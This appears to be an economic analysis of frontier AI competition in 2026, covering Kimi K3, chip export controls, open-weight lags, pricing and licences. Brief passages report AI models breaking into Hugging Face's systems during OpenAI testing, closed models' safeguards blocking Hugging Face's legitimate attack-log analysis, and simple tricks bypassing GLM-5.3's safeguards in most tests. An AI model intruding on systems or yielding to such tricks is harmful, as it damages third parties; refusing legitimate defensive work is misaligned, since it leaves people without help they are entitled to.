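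If a follower could skip all the experiments, it would spend nearly everything on final runs. Neither Chinese company came close. MiniMax's higher share fits the theory slightly, but it falls to about 12% when its video models are excluded, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. Both companies spent far less on experiments than OpenAI did, but their models were also weaker, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference came from following.

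### Ten times cheaper each year, or three

Methods and data keep improving, so a developer needs less compute each year to reach the same ability. The size of this yearly gain is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, including Amodei's, of three- to fourfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* guesses tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

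*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher number. It comes from MIRI, a research group that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, and it measures how quickly the compute needed for a given level of ability falls after some model first reaches that level. The weighted average is a drop of about 60-fold a year. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version objected that a few wasteful models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, produce most of this result, because almost any later model looks efficient beside them. That is a fair criticism of the number as a measure of progress in algorithms. But a follower may care more about the 60-fold figure, since it can wait for someone else to do the wasteful run.

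K2.5 came out 173 days after GPT-5. At tenfold a year, ordinary progress over that time would reduce the compute needed by

10^(173/365) ≈ 3

which leaves nearly a fourfold difference to explain. Fiftyfold a year would explain a factor of 6.4, still short of 11. The rest could be an error in the GPT-5 estimate, good engineering at Moonshot, or the savings from following, including distillation.

The 2.5-fold gain in efficiency that Moonshot reports for K3 over K2 took a year, which puts it at the low end of the estimates, and Moonshot had to spend more compute as well. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP for each active parameter and each token. K2 has 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025):

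6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so training it on the same amount of text as K2 would take 3.25 times as much compute. Combined with the better methods, that is like training K2 with eight times the compute. By this estimate, the better methods account for less than half of the improvement.

Some methods also help a rich company more than a poor one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* distinguishes methods that save the same proportion of compute at every scale from those whose savings change with scale. Gundlach's team reports in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that the benefits of new algorithms from 2012 to 2023 grew with model size. In one comparison, replacing an older type of network with a transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed 6.3-fold in a tiny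 run and 26-fold in a run 30 times larger. Those runs were millions of times smaller than a modern one, so the exact numbers are not a reliable guide to today's models. But if the pattern holds, a published method can widen the gap between a rich company and a poor one even when both adopt it.

### Running K3 after the download

K3's weights are free, but the chips running it must hold all 1.56 terabytes of them in fast memory. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, reports that K3 barely fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the previous B200s. AMD (2026) got it running on eight of its MI355X chips. The cloud company Hyperstack used 32 older H100s, at $64 an hour. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 20 of them could hold the weights but would have almost no room left for customers' conversations.

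$64 × 24 hours × 365 days ≈ $561,000 a year

Moonshot recommends at least 64 closely linked chips, which would cost about $1.1 million a year at the same price per chip. K3 contains 896 sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to 16 of them. When the experts are spread over many chips, each chip stores fewer of them and has more memory left for conversations. But tokens then travel constantly between chips, so the links must be very fast.

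Whether this is worth paying depends on how busy the chips are. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens. Leaving aside what it charges for input, someone renting Hyperstack's 32 chips would have to produce this much to match the price:

$64 ÷ $15 ≈ 4.3 million tokens an hour, or about 1,200 a second

One person reading 100 tokens a second would use a twelfth of that, so each million tokens would cost about $178. A hospital running a private copy for a few doctors would therefore pay mostly for idle hardware. A company with thousands of users might save money by running its own copy, and everyone else can buy K3 from a host that spreads the cost over many customers. Serving costs limit who can run the model themselves, which matters for privacy and independence from providers, but they don't stop a cloud company from selling it.

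Moonshot itself ran short of compute. On 19 July 2026, three days after launching K3, it stopped taking new consumer subscriptions, though its API stayed open. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions*, report that requests over 48 hours had come close to the limit of Moonshot's capacity, and that the company reserved its chips for existing subscribers. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, links the pause to China's difficulty in getting AI chips.

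That is probably part of the explanation, though no company can install thousands of chips in two days, and Anthropic also rationed Fable 5 at launch. A longer shortage would limit how many customers Moonshot could take from the American companies, however good K3 was. Moonshot published the weights eight days after the pause, which allowed hosts with more chips to serve those customers, so Moonshot could gain users without necessarily gaining revenue.

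### From a paper to a rival's model

K3 also shows how quickly a method can spread. A standard language model compares each new token with every earlier one, so long documents take a lot of memory and time to process. In late 2024, researchers building on an earlier design called Mamba introduced Gated DeltaNet, which instead keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it as the model processes the text.

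Moonshot published its own refinement, Kimi Delta Attention, in 2025, with code and an experimental model, Kimi Linear. On inputs of a million tokens, it cut memory use by up to 75% and produced text up to six times as fast, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. By July 2026 Moonshot was using it in three-quarters of K3's attention layers. Alibaba had moved its Qwen models to a related design, and Ai2, Lambert's former institute, had used Gated DeltaNet in one of its models, as he wrote in Interconnects. The idea had gone from a research paper to a frontier-scale model in less than two years.

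Ideas travel in the other direction too. K3 arranges its experts using LatentMoE, a method from Nvidia. Moonshot then published the code that runs Kimi Delta Attention on Nvidia's chips, and an outside programmer, Shikhar Mishra, made it faster on the H100. Within a day, vLLM's developers had tested his version on newer hardware, and they later built it into their own software. Moonshot and everyone else who wanted to use the method got this engineering help for free.

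*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, argues that this kind of sharing helps Chinese laboratories stay near the frontier with few chips. Ideas also spread when employees change companies. *High stakes for nations in the great AI race*, from the AI researcher Andrew Ng's newsletter, describes American companies hiring one another's key staff to learn how a competitor did something. It calls this a slow and expensive way to spread knowledge compared with what happens in China, where companies publish more and also poach each other's employees.

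American companies now publish much less about their best models. Epoch AI's table has no compute estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Architecture fills most of the papers, but training data may be the more valuable secret. Epoch AI thinks that better data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning, accounts for most of the recent gains in efficiency. A rival can read how K3's layers work and still not know which problems its makers trained it on. This helps explain why Chinese companies went to such trouble to collect Claude's answers.

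SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a repeating cycle in which one laboratory finds something important and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. On this view, a secret protects a laboratory's lead only until the others work it out.

### What chip controls hold back

The United States restricts sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, and of the machines and fast memory that Chinese manufacturers would need to make their own. The limits have changed several times. Nvidia designed the H800, which DeepSeek used, and later the H20 to comply with them. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is more powerful than either chip but is not Nvidia's best.

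Chinese manufacturers can't yet fill the gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028, because Nvidia's output is growing faster. China has plenty of electricity for data centres, so chips are the main constraint for now, as TIME notes.

Chinese laboratories are short of compute. Moonshot ran one test of AI research skills on H20 chips, according to its notes on *Kimi K3*, although the test's official version uses the more powerful H100. When Lambert joked to Moonshot's researchers that someone at OpenAI might have a few thousand H100s to work with, they were shocked. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined.

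Export controls don't explain all of that difference. Kyle Chan told the House committee on China in April 2026 that Chinese start-ups lack both chips and capital. Lifting the controls would quickly ease the chip shortage, but China's six leading AI companies still couldn't match American spending, because they earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Moonshot's pause is better evidence that the controls limit Chinese companies, since Moonshot was turning away people who wanted to pay.

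There is also evidence of evasion, but little of it is public. Lambert wrote in July that he was hearing more about Chinese laboratories getting meaningful amounts of training compute by skirting the controls, and that outsiders can measure very little of this. Renting compute makes it harder to tell which chips a laboratory is using. MiniMax rents all its research compute, and Z.ai rents most of it.

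Amodei argues that the controls are what keep China from overtaking the United States. In May 2026 he estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released K3, which came close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on several important benchmarks (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). K3 made a comfortable American lead look less likely, though it doesn't directly refute his estimate, because the benchmarks mostly tested skills other than hacking.

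The usual reply to Amodei is that a shortage of chips made Chinese laboratories efficient, and this seems partly right. DeepSeek's GRPO saves memory, and Moonshot's Attention Residuals, which let each layer choose which earlier layers to draw on, needed 20% less training compute to match a standard design's performance. A company with chips to spare has less reason to look for such savings.

But Moonshot published both the method and the code. If an American company with ten times the chips adopts it, both save 20% and the American one still has ten times as much effective compute. Efficiency gives a company with few chips an advantage only while others don't have the same methods. The reply also doesn't show that Chinese laboratories would have done worse with more chips. They would probably have found fewer tricks and trained bigger models. The controls seem to have slowed them without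 keeping them far behind, but it's hard to know by how much, because nobody can see what Moonshot would have built with OpenAI's budget.

### When the model helps build the next one

All of this assumes that people do the research. If AI does more of it, a company's best model becomes one of its research tools, which the company can use for months before anyone else can.

Suppose a company keeps each new model to itself for three months, and the model makes its research 20% faster. It gains

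3 months × 20% = 0.6 months

on competitors who have no such help. With four new models a year, that is a little over two months. If the private model doubled the speed of research instead, the company would gain a full year of progress every year. Its lead would grow only if these gains were larger than what competitors recovered through papers, hiring and distillation, and today's followers recover a lot.

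AI is already doing some of this work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex added very-high-effort code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. That is a large increase, but building a coding tool is different from discovering how to train a better model. Late in the development of Moonshot's K3, an early version of the model did most of the work of speeding up the low-level code that runs on the chips.

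Moonshot's example also shows that followers have AI help too. They can use their own models and, until someone blocks them, American ones. But they lack the chips to run thousands of AI researchers and test their ideas. If research labour becomes cheap for everyone, progress will be limited by compute for experiments, and a company with ten times as much of it may widen its lead.

The same scarcity could also slow the leader. Economists ask how much software efficiency rises when research effort doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, each improvement makes a bigger one possible and progress accelerates. If it less than doubles, the acceleration fades. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's essay on software progress, suspects that many apparent gains from research really came from training larger models, which millions of virtual researchers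 couldn't do without more chips. He considers a runaway acceleration unlikely, but gives roughly a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a single year. According to another Epoch AI report, from July 2026, even millions of virtual researchers would struggle to divide up their work and combine the results.

K3 offers some evidence that the American lead was not yet compounding quickly. In July 2026, after the leading companies had used AI in their own research for at least a year, this open-weight model came closer to them than any had since R1. However, the public rankings include only released models, so they would not have shown whether OpenAI or Anthropic had a much better model in internal use.

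## How long a lead lasts and what it earns

A company with the best model can charge extra for it until customers can get something as good elsewhere. Estimates of how far open-weight models trailed closed ones in 2026 range from about two months to eight, mostly because researchers tested different things.

### How to measure a lag

To measure a lag, a researcher gives many models the same tests and combines each model's results into one score. When a new open-weight model comes out, the researcher finds the first closed model that scored at least as high and counts the days since its release. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka did this on 3 December 2026 with a new index from Artificial Analysis. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives these lags:

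| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

R1 was further behind at release than Llama 3.1 had been, but it alarmed investors far more. K3's 95 days are counted from 23 April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

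An open-weight model's lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better one, so the average over several months is longer than the lag on release day. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. Moonshot had sold K3.1 Pro through its API since 23 October, so a customer who didn't need the weights could buy a match for Claude Fable 5.1 after 52 days.

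In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the state of the art by three months on average, or about 7 points on its capability score. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) repeated the measurement for Epoch the following May and found a gap of four months, or 8 points.

That increase is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But Epoch AI gives K2.6 a range of 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5, then eight months old, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after K2.6.

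### Two months or eight for the same model

DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, shows how much the choice of tests matters. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put it about eight months behind the American frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked level with models about two months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, got a similar answer from an older Artificial Analysis index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested only hacking and got results in between.

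| Who measured | Tests | V4 Pro's lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Tests it chose itself | About 2 months |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis' older index | 2.2 months |
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | Attack on a simulated company network | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | Five fields, including private tests | About 8 months |

Easy tests make models look closer than they are. CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability and each task has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference:

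chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which an extra 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so on any task GPT-5.5's odds should be better by a factor of

3^(460 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5

| V4 Pro's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's expected chance |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 10% | 58% |

The same difference in ability appears as a gap of 9 percentage points on an easy test and 48 on a hard one. CAISI's results roughly follow this pattern. On a set of competition maths problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

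PortBench is also private, so developers can't train on its questions. Questions from public tests can end up in training data by accident. A developer can also train a model on similar questions, which can raise its score faster than its general ability. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which makes its figure of eight months more credible than DeepSeek's figure of two. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip export controls and benefits from evidence that they work.

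In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its main index so that 60% of it uses private questions or answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, by 3 points on the old version and by 12 on the new one, where it scored 46 to Opus's 58. The best model that people could already download scored 32 on the new version, less than Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

Tuning to public tests can't explain all of that change, because the firm also changed the subjects it tested. It dropped a test of office work on which K3.1 Pro had come third and added one on scientific computing, on which K3.1 Pro scored 34% and the best closed model scored 63%. K3.1 Pro still beat every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. A company that mostly needs that kind of work could reasonably say there was no lag.

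### Where K3 stood

By release date alone, K3 looked almost level with the closed models GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, puts its release seven days after Sol and 37 days after Fable 5, but argues that the benchmark results overstated how close it was. On the ranking site Arena, K3 beat both models at front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that people see. Until then, American officials and companies had taken comfort in estimates of a 6- to 12-month lead, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

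Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 took about 2.5 times as long per task as Fable 5 on a test of long office projects. K3 used 83 turns per task, partly because it called its tools repeatedly.

Kimi K3 was much further behind at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, and the strongest American models completed 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest American models succeeded in 20 on average. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer of Fable would have got less help than the testers did.

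In mid-2026, UK AISI estimated the lag for hacking in general at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, gave a similar figure, using Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. The lag may be longer for hacking because distillers get few answers to hacking questions.

It may not stay longer. K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out after Barry's estimate, is K3 with more post-training. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in three months the model's scores rose from 58% to 95% on one hacking test and from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

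All these lags leave out models that companies have built but not released. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations 63 days before it released Fable 5 to the public. If Mythos Preview was already as good as Fable 5, Ergo was 238 days behind what Anthropic had, instead of 175. The shorter figure is the relevant one for competition, because a model brings in little money before customers can buy it.

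### A simple model of a lead

The following figures are invented. A company sells a model for 12 months. After paying to run it, the company earns $1 billion a month while the model is ahead and $0.3 billion a month once rivals have matched it. If the lead lasts L months:

earnings = L × $1 billion + (12 − L) × $0.3 billion

| Lead | Earnings | Profit if training cost $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $6.4 billion | $1.4 billion |
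| 2 months | $5.0 billion | 0 |
| None | $3.6 billion | −$1.4 billion |

Only the four-month lead makes a profit. Each extra month is worth $0.7 billion, so the difference between two of the published estimates of the lag could decide whether a training run pays for itself. If the next model costs $10 billion to train and earns no more than this one, the company needs a lead of just over nine months to break even.

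Now suppose customers need three months to test a rival's model and move their software to it. The company keeps earning $1 billion a month for those three months.

| Lead | Earnings with slow switching | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $8.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 2 months | $7.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| None | $5.7 billion | $0.7 billion |

Even a company with no lead makes money. But slow switching helps only a company that already has the customers. A challenger with a better model would have to wait three months for them to switch, and by then the established company might have caught up.

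The model does not specify who matches the leader. It is usually another closed company, which catches up sooner than the open-weight lags suggest. An AI model typically holds the top place for only about seven weeks, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, which credits Epoch AI for the figure. In the invented example, a seven-week lead would earn $4.7 billion, slightly less than the training cost. However, a closed rival may not undercut the leader by much, because it has to pay for its own training, unlike a company that hosts a downloaded model.

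Closed rivals can also lead in different areas. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on Epoch's index when the model was released, but that Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead on software engineering. Each company could then charge extra to the customers who cared most about the area where its model led.

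### What models cost in late 2026

| Model | Type | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $4 | $20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | $2 | $10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | $2 | $10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May) | Open-weight | $1.74 | $3.48 |

Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that OpenAI charges the same price for GPT-6.1 Sol as Moonshot does for K3.1 Pro. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 9 points higher on the new Artificial Analysis index. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost $30 per million output tokens in July, so OpenAI cut the price by two-thirds in about three months. It isn't clear how much of that cut was a response to K3 and how much came from cheaper computing or competition with Anthropic.

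Moonshot, by contrast, at first raised its price, from $4 per million output tokens for K2.6 to $15 for K3. The Decoder took this as a sign that the era of very cheap Chinese frontier models was ending. So a company that gives its weights away can still charge more as it gets closer to the frontier, but three months later Moonshot charged a third less for K3.1 Pro, a better model, than it had for K3.

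Amazon's Ergo competes on price. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

Token prices can mislead because some models use many more tokens than others. In July, K3 cost $0.94 per task on Artificial Analysis' index and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04, although Sol's output tokens were twice as expensive. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04. On the harder index that followed in October, Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest effort setting, at $10.04 per task, and 35 at its lowest, at $0.98. Anthropic can therefore sell the same model to customers who want the best answer and to those who want a cheap one.

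### Who uses which models, and who earns the money

Closed models have kept most of the paid market even when cheaper alternatives were as good. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can send requests to many companies' models. About 80% of the tokens went to closed models, at roughly six times the average price of open ones. From those two figures, closed models' share of the money was about

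(80 × 6) ÷ (80 × 6 + 20 × 1) = 96%

Many customers chose a closed model when an open one was cheaper and better on benchmarks. Nagle and Yue estimated that switching to the open models in those cases would have saved buyers across the whole market about $25 billion in 2025.

Technical difficulty can't explain much of this, since changing models on OpenRouter takes a small edit to a customer's software. Some buyers may not have known about the alternatives, or may not have wanted to spend time testing them. Others may have noticed weaknesses that the benchmarks missed, in which case the real savings are smaller than they appear. Open-weight models fell much further behind on the new Artificial Analysis index, which makes that last explanation more plausible.

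By the summer of 2026, people were using open-weight models much more. Fireworks, an American company that hosts them, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to SemiAnalysis, which sells data on AI companies' finances. That is twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March, though OpenAI's traffic had probably grown since then. SemiAnalysis says almost nobody used R1 for valuable work, whereas K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich.

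By then, Anthropic's annualized sales had passed $65 billion, and its valuation of $965 billion was about 15 times that. If Anthropic kept 30% of its sales as profit, a figure assumed for illustration, and didn't grow, it would take almost 50 years to earn its valuation. Investors were therefore paying for many future models, each of which would need a lead or loyal customers.

Costs can easily exceed sales. *OpenAI Is Growing Fast and Burning Through Piles of Money* (Isaac and Griffith, 2024) reported that in September 2024 OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion that year on $3.7 billion of revenue. Investors covered the difference, and by August 2026 they valued OpenAI at $852 billion. A company valued that highly can survive several models that lose money, which the 12-month example leaves out.

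### Why customers stay

A customer moving to a cheaper model has to test it on its own tasks, rewrite instructions tuned to the old model, and find out how the new one fails. If switching costs $200,000 and halves the customer's annual bill, a company that spends $1 million a year on Claude recovers the cost in under five months. One that spends $50,000 a year would need eight years, so it would probably stay even if the rival's model were just as good.

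Agents make it harder for customers to switch providers. An agent that has worked for a company for months has notes, permissions and connections to other software. If the provider stores these, as OpenAI's service on Amazon's cloud does, a customer who leaves has to rebuild them. Customers can't take Claude's encrypted reasoning with them either.

Reliability matters more as jobs get longer. If a job has 50 steps and any error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61% of jobs, while one that gets 98% right finishes 36%. Those two models would look nearly equal on many benchmarks. The service has to be reliable too. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers three days after launching K3.

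A large company usually also has a contract with its provider. It may have promised to spend a certain amount or spent months getting approval from its lawyers and security staff. A new provider has to pass the same checks, and a Chinese developer may not. The company can have an American host run the Chinese model so that no data goes to China, but it still has to trust the model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but a bank that wanted to offer GLM-5.3 to the public would have to check the safeguards for itself.

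Trust can also count against closed providers, as it did when Anthropic withdrew Fable for 19 days.

### Why they leave

The rush to K3 showed that some customers move within days. Most were buying subscriptions and had little software to adapt. Programmers can switch almost as easily when a tool such as Cursor offers several companies' models in one menu.

Businesses switch AI providers more slowly, but Anthropic's growth suggests that they do switch. OpenAI had the best-known product and a long head start, yet by August 2026 investors valued Anthropic more highly. Much of Anthropic's revenue came from coding and agents, where many customers were new to AI and had no existing provider. A company with an early lead can therefore lose a growing market while keeping most of its existing customers.

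Running several models at once makes it even easier to leave a provider. If a company sends difficult requests to Claude and routine ones to DeepSeek, the closed provider keeps the customer but loses the routine requests. The company can then change the proportions whenever prices change.

### Commodity or premium product?

The case that models will become a commodity, like electricity or wheat, doesn't require open-weight models to be the best, because most jobs have a fixed difficulty. Sorting a hospital's mail is no harder in 2027 than in 2026, and once a cheap model can do it well, developers can't charge a high price for a later frontier model to do it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip caught up with the frontier within a year. On this view, developers can charge a premium for each new model for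 a few months, on the jobs that have just become possible. Cheaper models can then do those jobs too, while the next training run costs more than the last.

The opposing case is that the most valuable work keeps shifting to the most capable models. According to scaling01, the length of the software tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, if the leading model can do two days of an engineer's work without help, a model four months behind can do one day's work, and a model eight months behind can do half a day's. Customers would pay much more for the longer jobs because they replace more of an engineer's time.

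Amazon's figures for Ergo show how a dearer model can be the better buy. Suppose Opus 5.5 costs $10 per task and Ergo $1. Over 100 tasks, Ergo saves $900 but fails 20 more of them. It comes out ahead only if each extra failure costs less than

$900 ÷ 20 = $45

At $100 an hour, an engineer's repairs cost about $45 after 27 minutes. A company should pay for Opus, even at ten times the price, if the alternative is code that takes an afternoon to fix.

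But if an automatic test can detect each failure, Ergo can simply try again. With two independent attempts it would solve

1 − 0.35² ≈ 88%

of the tasks for about $1.35 each, beating Opus for much less money. That is optimistic, because a model tends to fail the same tasks again. Still, it suggests where the premium will last longest. Cheap models should win work that a computer can check, such as converting code that already has good tests. Closed models have a better chance of keeping work where a mistake is expensive or hard to notice, such as a legal opinion or a new system's design.

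Up to 2025, spending supported the premium case, since closed models took about 96% of the money spent on OpenRouter. In 2026, the volume of work going to hosts such as Fireworks shifted the evidence towards the commodity case, and OpenAI's price cuts suggest that closed companies no longer expect to charge a premium for everything. Fable 5.2 still costs four times as much as K3.1 Pro, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes how much of its revenue comes from work that a cheaper model would get wrong.

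## Who releases open weights, and whether they will go on

A customer who can't get a closed model, or can't afford it, can often download a substitute. Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open weights, needed one in July 2026 after an intruder broke into its systems. Swift recounts that its staff gave thousands of entries from the attack logs to closed models for analysis, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the analysis with a Chinese open-weight model on their own servers. OpenAI later acknowledged that its own models had carried out the break-in while it was testing them with reduced refusals of hacking requests.

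Without a strong open-weight model, Hugging Face would have had to ask a provider for special access during an attack. If open-weight models were no longer available to download, restrictions on closed models would hurt many more customers. A small group of companies supplies most of those downloads. Axios reported that the five models that handled the most tokens on OpenRouter that July were all open-weight and came from the Chinese companies Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. Any of these companies could stop publishing its weights, and the Chinese government could tell all five to stop.

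### What a company gains by giving a model away

Giving away a model makes most sense for a company that earns its money elsewhere or needs to become better known. The gains in this table are partly inferred, since companies rarely explain their motives in full.

| Supplier | What it mainly sells | What it probably gains from open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | API access and subscriptions | Foreign users, and a share of what hosts earn |
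| DeepSeek | Cheap API access | Worldwide attention |
| Z.ai | API access and coding subscriptions | Programmers who try the model and later pay |
| Alibaba | Cloud computing, among much else | Customers for its cloud |
| Mistral | Models and support for businesses | Customers, many in Europe, that want to run AI themselves |
| Nvidia | Chips | More demand for chips |
| Amazon | Cloud computing, among much else | A model of its own to sell on its cloud |
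| OpenAI | ChatGPT and API access | Developers' goodwill, at little cost in sales |

Lambert argues in Interconnects that most Chinese laboratories, like OpenAI and Anthropic, want to build the best model. They published weights because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from Silicon Valley. An American engineer who would not send company data to an unknown start-up in Beijing might still try its model on his own server. Publishing probably also helps recruitment, because researchers can show others what they have built.

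Z.ai drew attention to GLM-5.3-Flash by first offering it free and anonymously, under the name Ox Alpha. Programmers spent days guessing who had made it. Brand and Lambert (2026) note in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* that releasing a model anonymously also protects its developer from the suspicion of having tuned it to the benchmarks, since people form an opinion before they see any scores.

AI models and Nvidia's chips are complements, meaning that people use them together, so when models get cheaper, customers can afford more chips. Suppose a customer spends $100 a month on AI, of which $60 is the model developer's margin and $40 pays for computing. If a free model removes the margin, the same $100 buys two and a half times as much computing. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October, according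 to Zhou.

Amazon has interests on both sides. It earns money when customers run Ergo on its cloud, but it also sells Claude and is one of Anthropic's largest backers. OpenAI took less risk when it released two open-weight models in August 2025, because it kept GPT-5 closed.

Giving a model away also hurts competitors that sell one. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". Lambert agrees that free models cut closed companies' margins, which leaves them less to invest in new models and makes it harder for them to raise money. He thinks this is good for society because it spreads AI more widely and leaves less power with a few companies. The Chinese government could also benefit. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the research firm Trivium China, writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that the popularity of these models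 gives China a chance to make other countries dependent on its technology.

### Meta closes its best model

Meta was once the best-known supplier of open weights. According to Stanford HAI, many Chinese laboratories began by building on Meta's Llama models. By July 2026 Meta's strongest model was Muse Spark 1.1, and Meta kept its weights private.

Meta hasn't given up on open weights. Brand and Lambert report that it has moved its open models to Apache 2.0, a standard licence with far fewer conditions than Llama's, and it signed the industry's letter supporting open weights. But Meta earns its money from advertising, so it doesn't need to sell access to a model. If such a company keeps its best work private, another source of income doesn't guarantee that a supplier will keep publishing weights.

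### What the licences forbid

Unlike Meta, Chinese developers still publish their best models, but several now attach conditions. DeepSeek released V3 under its own licence and switched to the MIT licence with R1, and many others did the same in 2025. In 2026 some of the strongest models came with terms aimed at the companies that host them.

| Model | Condition | Who has to meet it |
|---|---|---|
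| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Keep the copyright notice | Anyone who passes on copies |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | Display the name "Kimi K2" | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Sign an agreement with Moonshot | Hosts with over $20 million in revenue in 12 months |
| Qwen3.8 Max, 2026 | Negotiate a commercial licence | Hosts and AI-assistant businesses with over $50 million in revenue |
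| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Pass Z.ai's security review | Hosts with over $10 billion in revenue in 12 months |

The Qwen figure comes from Forkast. K3 also has a display rule like K2's.

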